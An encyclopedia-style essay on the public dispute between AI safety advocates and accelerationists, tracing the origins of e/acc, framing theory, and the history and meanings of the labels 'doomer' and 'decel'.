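# How AI "doomers" and "accelerationists" labelled and framed each other

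## The two camps and how framing is studied

Since 2022 a public dispute has grown over how fast companies should build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and how far governments should restrain them. Safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that its development needs limits. Accelerationists argue that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with little or no new regulation. The camps have argued over evidence and policy, and they have also labelled each other. Accelerationists call their opponents "doomers" and "decels", safety advocates call accelerationists reckless, and each side has called the other a cult. People use these labels as shorthand for arguments. Someone who calls an opponent a decel, for instance, is asserting that the opponent wants technology to slow down, whatever reasons the opponent gives.

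### What each camp holds

Safety advocates start from the alignment problem, which is how to make sure that an AI system more capable than people pursues goals that people share. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that some now want to "hit the brakes" because they think the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder. One of them is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

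Concern about AI risk is much older than the dispute. MIRI turned to these risks in 2005, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and for years wealthy entrepreneurs supported such work much as financiers support the arts. Part of the money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, this small subculture began speaking for one side of a public controversy.

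Accelerationists start from the harm done by delay. In a live Twitter audio discussion in early 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that the main trouble since the 1970s has been stagnation, and that without growth politics becomes a fight over how to divide a fixed amount. A volunteer transcript survives as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Others in the camp argue, according to Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, that AI will save lives and that people today therefore owe it to future generations to develop it quickly.

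Few accelerationists would accept the description "people who ignore risk". The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the online movement at the centre of this camp, have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which one of them called "reliability engineering". The two camps disagree about how likely an irreversible disaster is and who should set the pace of AI development.

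### How e/acc began

The name "e/acc" dates from a Twitter exchange on 31 May 2022, which Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces. A user called @creatine_cycle joked about having just invented a philosophy "with the boys" and tagged Beff Jezos (a pun on Jeff Bezos), bayeslord and swarthy (@zestular). Swarthy replied "e/acc. effective accelerationism" and published an essay on Substack the same day. On 1 June Beff Jezos described e/acc as the reaction of machine-learning engineers who were fed up with "technocrats and authoritarians" seeking control of AI.

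Effective accelerationism (e/acc) borrowed both words of its name. "Accelerationism" came from the philosopher Nick Land's writing on capitalism. Land's followers on Twitter had already split into left, right and "unconditional" varieties, each with its own "/acc" tag. "Effective" came from effective altruism (EA). Beff Jezos recalled in the 2023 Space that EA was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit". The older accelerationists were not pleased. Xenogothic (2023), in *Effective Accelerationism*, called the newcomers centrists and was amused that Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, agreed. Tan described himself as a moderate Democrat and e/acc as nonpartisan.

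According to bayeslord, the idea took shape in Spaces held at three or four in the morning, with five or ten listeners, perhaps twenty. The founders put "a joke label" on beliefs that many people in technology already held, and they published short principles instead of long rebuttals, which gave critics less to attack. The founders told this story to a friendly audience after the name had caught on, and it makes their success sound rather easy. The surviving posts do support their account of who coined the name and when.

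Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022. They start from physics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive forms of that tendency. They then turn to Fisher's theorem, a result in population genetics. As they state it, average fitness in a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that regulation slows the improvement of civilisation as a whole because it reduces variety among firms and technologies. The step from genes to companies is weak because Fisher's theorem concerns heritable differences among organisms, and the founders extend it to "any collection of organisms", firms and states included, without showing that it holds for them.

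E/acc presents itself as leaderless, but Studio Dirt noted that Beff Jezos, with about 67,000 Twitter followers, was its best-known voice by the time Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon. Verdon had earlier worked in theoretical physics.

Sociologists use the term "countermovement" for a movement that makes claims contrary to those of an earlier one, and e/acc fits this definition well. The investor Joe Lonsdale describes it as a "cultural counterforce" to the degrowth and doomer movements. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021) compared 26 gun-control and 29 gun-rights groups in the United States and found marked differences between the two sides, although theorists had expected such pairs to be roughly symmetrical. The AI camps also look asymmetrical. Safety advocates had institutes and donors long before they had a public following, while e/acc found an audience first and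 gained prominent investors soon after. E/acc also began before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, when there was no mass campaign against AI, so its first target was a subculture and its ideas.

### More than two sides

Neither camp is unified. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported that week that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had written that the danger might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Two months later leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI while continuing to develop it. Each of these people counts as a safety advocate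 in at least one account.

Accelerationists are also hard to define as a group. An informal Twitter poll of e/acc followers split about evenly between left and right, and Andreessen said in the 2023 Space that he was unsure whether he was a full effective accelerationist. According to ITPro Today's spring 2023 guide, *Doomsday to Utopia*, the groups were fluid and insiders disagreed on basic definitions. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) added people whose main concern is revenue or national security.

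A third camp rejects both sides' framing. Critics of present-day harms argue that the urgent problems are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), is among the best known. Gebru called the first e/acc enthusiasts "absolutely bonkers", and has been equally harsh about the idea of a godlike machine that will either save or destroy humanity. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduced an interview with her by asking whether that story is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and power. The writer Molly White is equally dismissive of EA and e/acc, which she treats in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* as a thin veneer on the technology industry's old impulses.

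Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* compares the three positions through one text each: a problem statement by MIRI, Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and DAIR's research philosophy. MIRI puts survival first and wants an international halt or strict control. Andreessen wants growth and sees regulation as the obstacle. DAIR wants communities to have the right to refuse harmful systems even where engineers could build them. One text per camp is a small sample, but it is enough to show that DAIR's position is not a midpoint between the other two.

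Relations between present-harm critics and alignment researchers have often been bad. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collected the complaints. The critics say that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is hurting now, and alignment researchers answer that the critics insult them instead of making arguments. Yet the two groups support many of the same policies, and the paper traces their quarrel to a factual disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. The word "safety" is also disputed. If it refers only to extinction, then a biased policing system that misidentifies people is not a safety problem. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) observed that by June 2024 everyone claimed to support "AI safety" but meant different things by it.

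### Frames and counterframes

Sociologists call the way a group presents an issue its frame. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide a movement's framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and assigns blame. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan for carrying it out. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act.

The tasks constrain one another. Peace groups of the 1980s agreed that nuclear weapons threatened everyone but disagreed over whether to blame runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or the superpowers, and each answer implied a different remedy. Activists in the same movement found that stressing how severe and urgent the threat was weakened their own belief that they could do anything about it, and they compensated by appealing to duty. Warnings about AI carry a similar risk. In The Public's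 Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, one interviewee who was asked about smiling at the prospect of disaster replied that "there's nothing we can do about it".

Counterframing is an opponent's attempt to discredit or replace a movement's frame. The movement may respond by reframing, which Benford and Snow use to mean limiting the damage to its earlier claims. During the 1989 protests in China, students expected the state to call them counterrevolutionaries, so they presented their demands as reforms and chose tactics that fitted traditional ideas of devotion and self-sacrifice. Movements also change their language for other reasons, such as new audiences, new political openings and unexpected events, so it is safer to use "reframing" for any change in how a movement presents its claims and to treat the cause as a separate question. Benford and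 Snow also acknowledge that studies of framing contests seldom explain why one side wins, beyond the circular answer that its frame appealed to more people.

A group can also reappropriate a hostile label by taking it as its own name, which may weaken the insult. "Quaker" and "Tory" both began as terms of abuse.

### One sentence and three ways to attack it

New Hampshire Public Radio summed up Soares's position as "time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity". This line contains all three framing tasks. The diagnosis is that a machine more capable than people would destroy them. The remedy is to stop it, though that could mean either never building the machine or restraining it once it exists. "Time is running out" is the call to act, and it implies that some time remains. The line mentions no company or government, so it places the blame on the machine alone.

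An accelerationist can attack the diagnosis. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, calls such warnings nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). The founders of e/acc instead argued that a higher intelligence without consciousness would lose out in evolutionary competition, and that attachment to the human form will one day look like the belief that the sun circles the earth. The second claim nearly grants Soares's prediction but denies that it matters. A reader commented on the essay with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because her death is the "will of the universe". Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive of OpenAI, made the same objection in a joke reprinted in Language Log's *Effective X* (2023). He said that EA and e/acc are mostly the same people and differ only over whether humanity's end would be a problem.

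The remedy is easier for accelerationists to challenge, because they can allow that the danger may be real and still argue that central control would fail. In their view, regulators see only part of a complex system and rely on crude models of it, and if the people at the top become corrupt, no one below can correct them. Beff Jezos offered the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence, contrasting China's single national policy with American states that tried different rules and learned from the results. The argument has force where mistakes are survivable, but Soares claims that this one would not be, so the COVID-19 comparison assumes the point in dispute.

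Accelerationists can also attack the speaker. Beff Jezos said in the Space that people who want to slow technology "just want top down control", and he called deceleration and the pursuit of control the same goal. In his manifesto, Andreessen accuses critics of a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering. Such accusations don't change the probability of disaster, since a power-hungry person can be right about a danger, but they can still sway an audience. Benford and Snow list the speaker's credibility, and the fit between words and deeds, among the things that make a frame persuasive, and a chief executive who warns of extinction while building the technology is open to criticism on both. The phrase "time is running out" is not unique to safety advocates, and accelerationists are not the only people who question motives. In 2023, some observers suggested that Musk backed the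 six-month pause to catch up with his rivals.

### Labels and charges

Some of the terms in this debate are labels for people, such as "doomer" and "decel", while others are charges about conduct, such as "regulatory capture" and "reckless". Regulatory capture is the process by which rules come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. The charge that OpenAI sought it could be supported or refuted by evidence of what the company asked legislators for and which competitors the resulting rule would hurt. "Reckless" is vaguer, but one can still ask what the accused person did and which precautions they skipped.

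A label, by contrast, sorts people into a group. The person it describes can reject it, ignore it or adopt it with pride, whereas hardly anyone would proudly claim to be engaged in "regulatory capture". The distinction is not perfectly clean, since calling someone a "decel" also implies something about what they want, and calling a group a "cult" also accuses it of behaving in a certain way. Still, a charge can be rebutted with evidence in a way that a label cannot. No document can prove that a laboratory's chief executive is not a doomer, but the laboratory can answer a charge of capture by publishing its lobbying record.

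### Main events, 2022 to 2026

- May 2022: first posts under the name e/acc
- July 2022: the founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*
- November 2022: release of ChatGPT
- March 2023: open letter for a six-month pause
- May 2023: Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction
- October 2023: Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"
- November 2023: removal and return of Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI
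- May 2024: departure of the head of OpenAI's "superalignment" team
- September 2025: publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*
- September 2026: public disagreement between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang over warnings of extinction

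## "Doomer": meanings, origin and objections

"Doomer" is the name that opponents most often give to safety advocates, but the word is older than the argument about AI. It once meant a judge, and Wiktionary's entry quotes Thomas Lodge, who called the heavens "doomers of men's deedes" in 1590. The modern sense, a person who expects disaster, developed on the internet.

### From the millennium bug to AI

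In the late 1990s people argued on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, about the millennium bug, the risk that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. On This Day Pre-Y2K's *Y2K Glossary* records the slang of those groups, in which a doomer was someone who predicted that the bug would end the world as we know it. Doomers as a group were called the "Doombrood". They called a critic a "DGI" (Doesn't Get It), or a "DWGI" (Doesn't Want to Get It) if they thought the critic had seen the evidence and preferred denial. On 3 January 2000, when the power was still on, a poster named Ken Winters complained that "the doomers" had enjoyed a head start of three to five years in which to write books and collect isolated stories (post reproduced in *On This Day Pre-Y2K*, 2000).

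By the mid-2000s, people were using "doomer" on forums about peak oil, the point when world oil production reaches its maximum and starts to fall. It is unclear whether the word came from Usenet or people coined it afresh. Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, reported that many people in that community "chafe at the label". Name-calling went the other way too. After Hemenway suggested that the end of cheap oil might bring unemployment and hardship but not collapse, hundreds of readers wrote in to call him a naive optimist and a "cornucopian", someone who thinks resources will never run short.

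In September 2018 users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, turned the word into a cartoon character, the Doomer, one of a series whose names rhymed with "boomer". He was a man in his twenties, dressed in black and smoking, who had "simply stopped trying". Journalists soon applied the word to people who thought it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe. Climate scientists such as Michael Mann attacked that attitude because they took the danger seriously and feared that despair would lead to inaction.

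When people began using "doomer" in debates about AI, the word therefore already suggested both a forecaster whose predictions had failed and a young man who had given up. It is too early to know whether the first description fits safety advocates. The second fits them poorly, because they write open letters and lobby governments.

Safety advocates themselves supplied the "doom" in "doomer". Their term "p(doom)" means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It seems to go back to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on a forum of the rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning. The term remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when well-known scientists began to give their own figures in public.

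The AI sense of "doomer" was in use by February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. On 23 February Tom Howard published "AGI Doomers, Not AGI, Will Doom Us All". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) Hall (2023) recommended the article on Twitter the next day and described "AGI Doomerism" as a kind of pessimism "on the ascendancy", which suggests that the word was probably coined somewhat earlier, perhaps in 2022. In March the blogger Scott Alexander, who is friendly to safety advocates, put "doomer" in the title of an essay explaining why he was less of one than some people. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* used the word that spring to attack newspapers for "populist scaremongering" about AI. In June 2024 Wiktionary still had no entry for the AI sense, though it listed senses related to oil and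 climate, as well as the sense "judge".

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, attributes the term "doomer" to the group's "rhetorical opponents". Howard's title fits that account but doesn't show who used the term first.

### Who counts as a doomer

People apply the word to at least four kinds of person:

- someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it
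- someone who thinks it probable
- someone who thinks it nearly certain
- a member of the social circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI

Speakers seldom say which meaning of "doomer" they intend, and even insiders disagree. When one rationalist asked a few people at a party in 2023 who counted as a doomer, some said it required a p(doom) of about 80%, some included anyone seriously worried, even at 5%, and others named particular researchers close to MIRI.

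The widest of these definitions matches the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023. Its single sentence calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and proposes no law, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks.

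Applied to real people, the definitions come apart quickly.

| Person and stated p(doom) | Possible enough to act on | Probable | Nearly certain | MIRI circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: up to 25% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Toby Ord, philosopher: 10% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton: 10–20%, or over 50% | Yes | Depends on the figure | No | No |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky: over 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
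| Timnit Gebru: rejects the extinction story | No | No | No | No |

Amodei is a difficult case for anyone who uses "doomer" to mean an opponent of AI development. He signed the statement and has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but his company builds some of the most capable models in the world. These facts support calling him a doomer, an accelerator or a troll. Salon (2024) counted the rationalists and effective altruists together as the "AI doomer camp" and argued that the camp's loudest voices had done more than anyone, including the accelerationists, to start and sustain the race towards AGI. Landau-Taylor agrees that they inspired the founding of OpenAI by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful. Moneywise reported that Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had coined a separate term, "doom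 trolling", for firms that solemnly describe the harms their models will cause while acting helpless to prevent them.

A researcher with a p(doom) of 10% is a doomer on the widest definition and on none of the others. Such researchers are not rare. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 14.4% and a median of 5% for the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or to similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within a hundred years. If the bar is set at 5%, at least half the respondents count as doomers, which is too many for the word to describe a fringe.

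These estimates are less precise than they look. Hinton's lower figure allows for the views of colleagues who are less worried, while the higher one is his own judgement alone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly led research at the US AI Safety Institute, put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of extinction from building it at about 20%. He is a borderline doomer if "doom" means irreversible damage, and well short of one if it means extinction. People also leave open what period their estimates cover and whether they assume that someone builds superintelligence. In 2024 Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* called the term a shibboleth, a password that marks the speaker as a member of the group. A participant in the discussion *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* objected that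 people with high numbers and people with low ones dismiss each other. P(doom) can still distinguish Ord from Yudkowsky, but it can't settle who counts as a doomer when speakers haven't agreed on the boundary.

Gebru meets none of the four tests, although she is as hostile to the AI industry as anyone in the table. Critics of present-day harms often don't want to be called doomers, and some use the word as an insult themselves. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by Internet of Bugs, argues that fear of superintelligence helps Silicon Valley, because companies can answer any attempt to slow them down by warning that China will get there first. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, uses the word in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* for people who believe that AGI is close. He faults them for years of warnings about uncontrollable machines that ignored what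 the humans in government might do with the technology. Neither critic seems to think that being pessimistic about AI is enough to make someone a doomer.

Yudkowsky meets every test for a "doomer", but even he is not a fatalist like the figure in the 4chan cartoon. He thinks disaster is close to certain on the present course, yet he still campaigns for an international halt. Fatalism, which is what "doomer" usually means in the climate debate, is uncommon among people who work on AI risk.

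"Thinks it probable" is the most defensible of the four meanings, because people can guard against a risk without expecting it to happen. But journalists and opponents often use the widest meaning, so a claim about what "doomers" believe may be true of Yudkowsky but false of most people who signed the 2023 statement.

### The argument inside the insult

"Doomer" can simply describe someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Used as an insult, it also implies roughly that such people hold this belief because of a gloomy temperament or loyalty to a gloomy group, that beliefs formed this way don't follow the evidence, and that nobody therefore needs to answer the reasons given for them.

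James Lewis dismisses claims of impending AI doom in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He writes that the question "is not whether they are right, since they are not", but why anyone makes such claims. His explanations include memories of the nuclear threat, lost faith in democratic government and the popularity of frightening stories online.

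Lewis offers some evidence that the warnings are wrong by listing many catastrophes that never came, from the famines forecast in 1964 to the population bomb and peak oil. A poor record is a fair reason to doubt the next forecast, but two of his own examples count against him. He grants that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, so fear of at least one technology has been justified. He also contrasts a pundit's 2019 statement that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with Covid-19's toll of 7 million. On Lewis's figures the pundit overstated the deaths, but the pandemic arrived within a year. And nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so people would find a history of false ones whether the risk was large or small.

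The claim about temperament is weaker still. Hemenway first used temperament to explain the peak-oil doomers, because optimists he knew expected a good future and pessimists a bad one, given the same information. He gave the idea up because many of the doomers expected something better to follow the collapse. Many AI safety advocates don't fit the explanation either. They are enthusiastic about technology in general and make an exception for advanced AI, whereas people with a gloomy disposition should be pessimistic about other technologies too. People also confuse thinking a bad outcome is likely with being despondent, though someone can think so and still be cheerful.

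Hemenway settled on culture instead, arguing that people raised in a Judeo-Christian society turn to the story of the apocalypse whenever times are uncertain. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council applies a similar theory to AI and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds that belief in AI catastrophe has psychological effects much like those of Christian movements that awaited the Last Judgment. But it also finds no fear of a technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution, which is some evidence against the cultural theory because rapid change should have produced such a fear. A defender of the theory could cite Hemenway's example of William Miller, whose 50,000 followers expected Judgment Day in 1844. Perhaps the anxiety was there and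 took a religious form, but a theory that fits both the presence and the absence of technological fear doesn't explain much about either.

Group loyalty is the most plausible of these explanations, because concern about AI did spread through a small, closely connected community. *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism* (2023) warned readers against evaluating the ideas "de novo", arguing that they came from people with peculiar habits of thought and a tendency to fall for the same bad ideas. Membership may well explain why someone started thinking about extinction, but it is much worse at explaining what they concluded. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, puts p(doom) at 1–10%, Ord at 10%, Christiano at 50% and Yudkowsky above 95%, though all four have close ties to the same two overlapping movements. Other prominent believers came from elsewhere. Hinton, Bengio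 and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, all interviewed for Garrison Lovely's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, had long careers in mainstream AI research.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regarded human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do. They disagreed about how fast capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expected countermeasures to keep pace, such as personal AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages the way email filters block spam. Yampolskiy compared guaranteeing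 safety to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century.

Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47). Having more premises does not make an argument sound, and the podcast's guests are hardly typical of either camp. Koçak and colleagues also stress that speakers' stated arguments may differ from their private reasoning, so the study cannot rule out temperament as a hidden cause. It does show that pessimists give reasons for critics to address, many of them about matters that evidence could inform.

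Even if temperament and loyalty explained every warning, the warnings could still be correct, since a gloomy or power-hungry person can be right about a danger. Hemenway said of his own subjects, "The apocalypts may be right this time." The same reasoning could be used just as easily against people who dismiss the danger. Marc Andreessen puts p(doom) at zero and has money invested in AI companies, but that doesn't make him wrong. Someone who cannot judge the technical arguments may reasonably trust a source less because of who is speaking. That justifies asking for better evidence, but not ignoring it once it is available.

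### The case for the word, and the 2023 debate

The best defence of "doomer" is that people need a short name for this group and the group has never agreed on one. According to Landau-Taylor, a critic, members first called their cause "AI safety", until people with smaller concerns than extinction took up the phrase. They switched to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky's deliberately clumsy "AI notkilleveryoneism" never caught on. Landau-Taylor apologises for being rude but writes "AI Doomers" anyway, adding that some of the people concerned have adopted the name for want of a better one. This defence has some merit, since a movement that lobbies governments and places staff in them will be discussed, and its critics can't be expected to describe it at length each time. Scholars use the word too. Koçak and colleagues call the two poles of the debate "doomers" and "boomers".

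Safety advocates debated the word "doomer" among themselves in 2023, after a member of a rationalist forum posted a case against it. The author worried mainly that the label turns a belief based on evidence into part of a person's identity, so that changing one's mind means standing apart from one's friends. The author admitted to having put such pressure on others by showing surprise at their p(doom). Other objections in the post were that outsiders had imposed the name, often with contempt, that it echoed the sneering "OK boomer", and that people meant different things by it. The author suggested saying "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned" instead, or just stating one's p(doom).

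In the replies, one reader thought that social media caused the tribalism and that changing a word would do nothing about it. Another advised treating anyone who said "doomer" as unserious, arguing that such labels are meant to make arguments easy to ignore. A third asked why the author was complaining on a forum that people who used the word didn't read, and guessed that they would answer "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers".

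In reply to that last objection, a commenter reported that people at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety work in Berkeley, and at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, commonly said "doomer" themselves, often without meaning it as an insult, because it described a real cluster of views. This is one person's observation, and nobody counted. The reader who had raised the objection had not known that anyone said the word offline. On reflection, the post's author said it was meant for people like these, who had picked up the term without much wish to mock anyone, and that the Twitter screenshots were included as evidence of hostile use.

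One participant who used the word this way listed the views it combined: a high p(doom), a belief that AI would change the world little before it became powerful enough to be very dangerous, and an expectation that advanced models would behave as highly rational agents. "AI pessimist" covered only the high p(doom), and would also include Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are pessimistic about AI but scathing about talk of doom. The participant suggested "MIRI-style pessimist" instead, and the author liked it. That name is more accurate than "doomer", which few people will associate with rational agents, but it means nothing to anyone who hasn't heard of MIRI.

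Another critic in the thread used "doomer" despite considering it rude, because "AI safety" now seemed to refer to other people with other aims and would have been inaccurate. The critic promised to switch as soon as the group settled on a name. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later proposed a scale that ran from "AGI risk fractionalists", below 2%, through "AGI-wary" and "AGI-alarmed" to "AGI-grim", above 80%. The scale would have distinguished Ord from Yudkowsky, but hardly anyone adopted it.

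## "Decel": the charge of wanting to slow progress

"Decel", an accelerationist term, is short for "decelerationist", someone who wants technological progress to slow down. According to DT Next's *The Automation Race*, e/acc's first members bonded in Twitter Spaces and group chats partly over "shared scorn" for "decels" and "doomers". In October 2023, the economics blogger Noah Smith explained the term to a wider audience in Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, calling it derogatory slang. Some people also use "decel" to mean deceleration. WordToolSet's *Decel* quotes a writer who noticed the word in the film *Mountainhead*, along with other "tech and finance bro jargon" such as p(doom).

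### The echo of "incel"

Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) gives the pronunciation of "decel" as DEE-sel, which sounds a lot like "incel". According to a Prospect article on incel slang, "incel" began as "invcels", an abbreviation of "involuntary celibates" that the founder of an early website used for the site. It now usually suggests a resentful man who blames women for his loneliness. Incels themselves later coined "volcel" (voluntary celibate) and "heightcel" (a man who is celibate because he is short), so by the time "decel" appeared, "-cel" was a recognisable and seldom flattering ending for a type of person.

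The echo adds contempt unrelated to AI by implying that a decel is timid and bitter as well as mistaken. That suited e/acc, whose founders wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes. The New Atlantis suggested that employees of the largest companies would best represent decels in technology. E/acc mocked these employees as "wagies" collecting their pay. Several of e/acc's early members had worked at such companies and disliked it, so they were partly insulting their own colleagues.

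The resemblance to "incel" may have started as an accident, since anyone who shortens "decelerationist" ends up with that syllable. "Safetycel" is better evidence that people noticed it. The word isn't short for anything longer, so whoever coined it must have treated "-cel" as an ending with its own meaning. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, listed "safetycels", who put safety first, separately from doomers and from decels, whom the article also called "de-growthers". "Safetypilled", which Gulf Times' *Backlash to backlash* (2023) applied to people who had become convinced that AI should slow down, uses another ending popular among incels. Public Seminar (2024) argued that incel terms reach the mainstream when they can lose their open misogyny, which is why "-pilled" spread and "femoid" didn't. "Decel" has lost the misogyny too, but it is still derisive.

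"Safetyist" is milder and can be a neutral description, but critics also use it for people who supposedly want to remove every risk from life, whatever the drawbacks. In a discussion at Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, one writer objected to being put on the "safetyist" side and called the division a false dichotomy.

The oldest word of this kind is "Luddite", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. It suggests hostility to machines themselves, whereas "decel" is, at least on its face, only about speed. Smith linked the two, suggesting that both movements grew out of periods of social unrest and that decels may just be crying "Stop the bus, we want to get off!" Like the insult "doomer", this explanation attributes their views to their mood.

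### A wish about pace

"Doomer" describes a belief about AI's outcome and "decel" a wish about its pace, and a person can be one without being the other. Someone who thinks extinction is certain and unavoidable has no reason to slow AI down. A translator who expects AI to take her work may want it slowed without believing that it will kill anyone. If Smith was right that job losses were the public's main fear about AI, most people who want it slowed are not doomers. TechCrunch, a technology news site, also listed the groups separately in the headline of a 2023 article, which survives as AIPressRoom's *Effective accelerationism, doomers, decels, and how to flaunt your AI priors* (2023).

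Calling someone a "decel" also shifts the discussion away from the danger of AI. A person called a doomer can answer with evidence about that danger, but a person called a decel has to show that they are not against progress. An accelerationist can use "decel" without taking any view on p(doom).

### What Cambridge recorded

On 29 July 2024, the Cambridge Dictionary blog defined a "decel" as someone who believes that AI and other new technologies are developing so quickly that they will probably cause "very serious problems", and that people should deliberately slow progress down. The same post defined "slop" and "e/acc". Its example of "decel" came from a TechCrunch article published on 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman. The example named Elon Musk and the other signatories of that year's pause letter, and added that decels still favoured building new AI: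 "they just want to be more careful about it."

The example doesn't fit the definition well. The definition covers AI "and other new technologies", but the letter asked for a pause in one line of AI research, and TechCrunch presented the signatories as people who wanted AI built. Cambridge also didn't indicate that the word is an insult, so a reader could take it for a neutral name, like "pacifist".

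Cambridge defines a decel by what the person believes and wants, but other writers used the term more broadly. Smith wrote that most decels probably wouldn't think of themselves that way, but that their attitudes work to slow progress. Gulf Times described a decel as "anyone who is standing in the way of progress". If only the effect counts, people can't escape the label by explaining what they want.

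### The argument in the label

The insult "decel" implies that new technology is the main source of human welfare, so people who slow it cause deaths and reduce wealth, whatever they intend.

Smith's evidence for this came mostly from outside AI. He credited mRNA vaccines with saving millions of lives from Covid and noted that researchers were adapting them to pancreatic cancer and malaria, while a popular movement campaigned against the vaccines. He made a similar argument about solar power, and considered the 1970s campaigners against nuclear energy the most successful decels in recent history. Marc Andreessen went further in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In Citation Needed's summary, he argued that people who want guardrails on technology are no better than murderers because they obstruct AI that might save lives.

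People do die when technology is delayed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the argument against delaying AI applies a point about technology in general to AI, and it includes only the deaths that delay would cause, not those that AI might cause.

A rough calculation shows how much that omission matters. About 60 million people die each year, in a world of about 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 60 million lives. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even counting only people alive today. Many accelerationists would reply that delay would not lower the risk, because less careful developers would catch up. They may be right,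 but that is a disagreement about risk, which calling someone a decel does not settle.

### One technology or all of them

Most people called decels reply that they want one technology slowed and are glad to see others move faster. One of Smith's readers agreed with him about most technological progress but added that "AI is different". The reader also objected to Smith's description of those worried about extinction as "a few online 'rationalists'", and pointed to the many computer scientists who had signed the 2023 statement.

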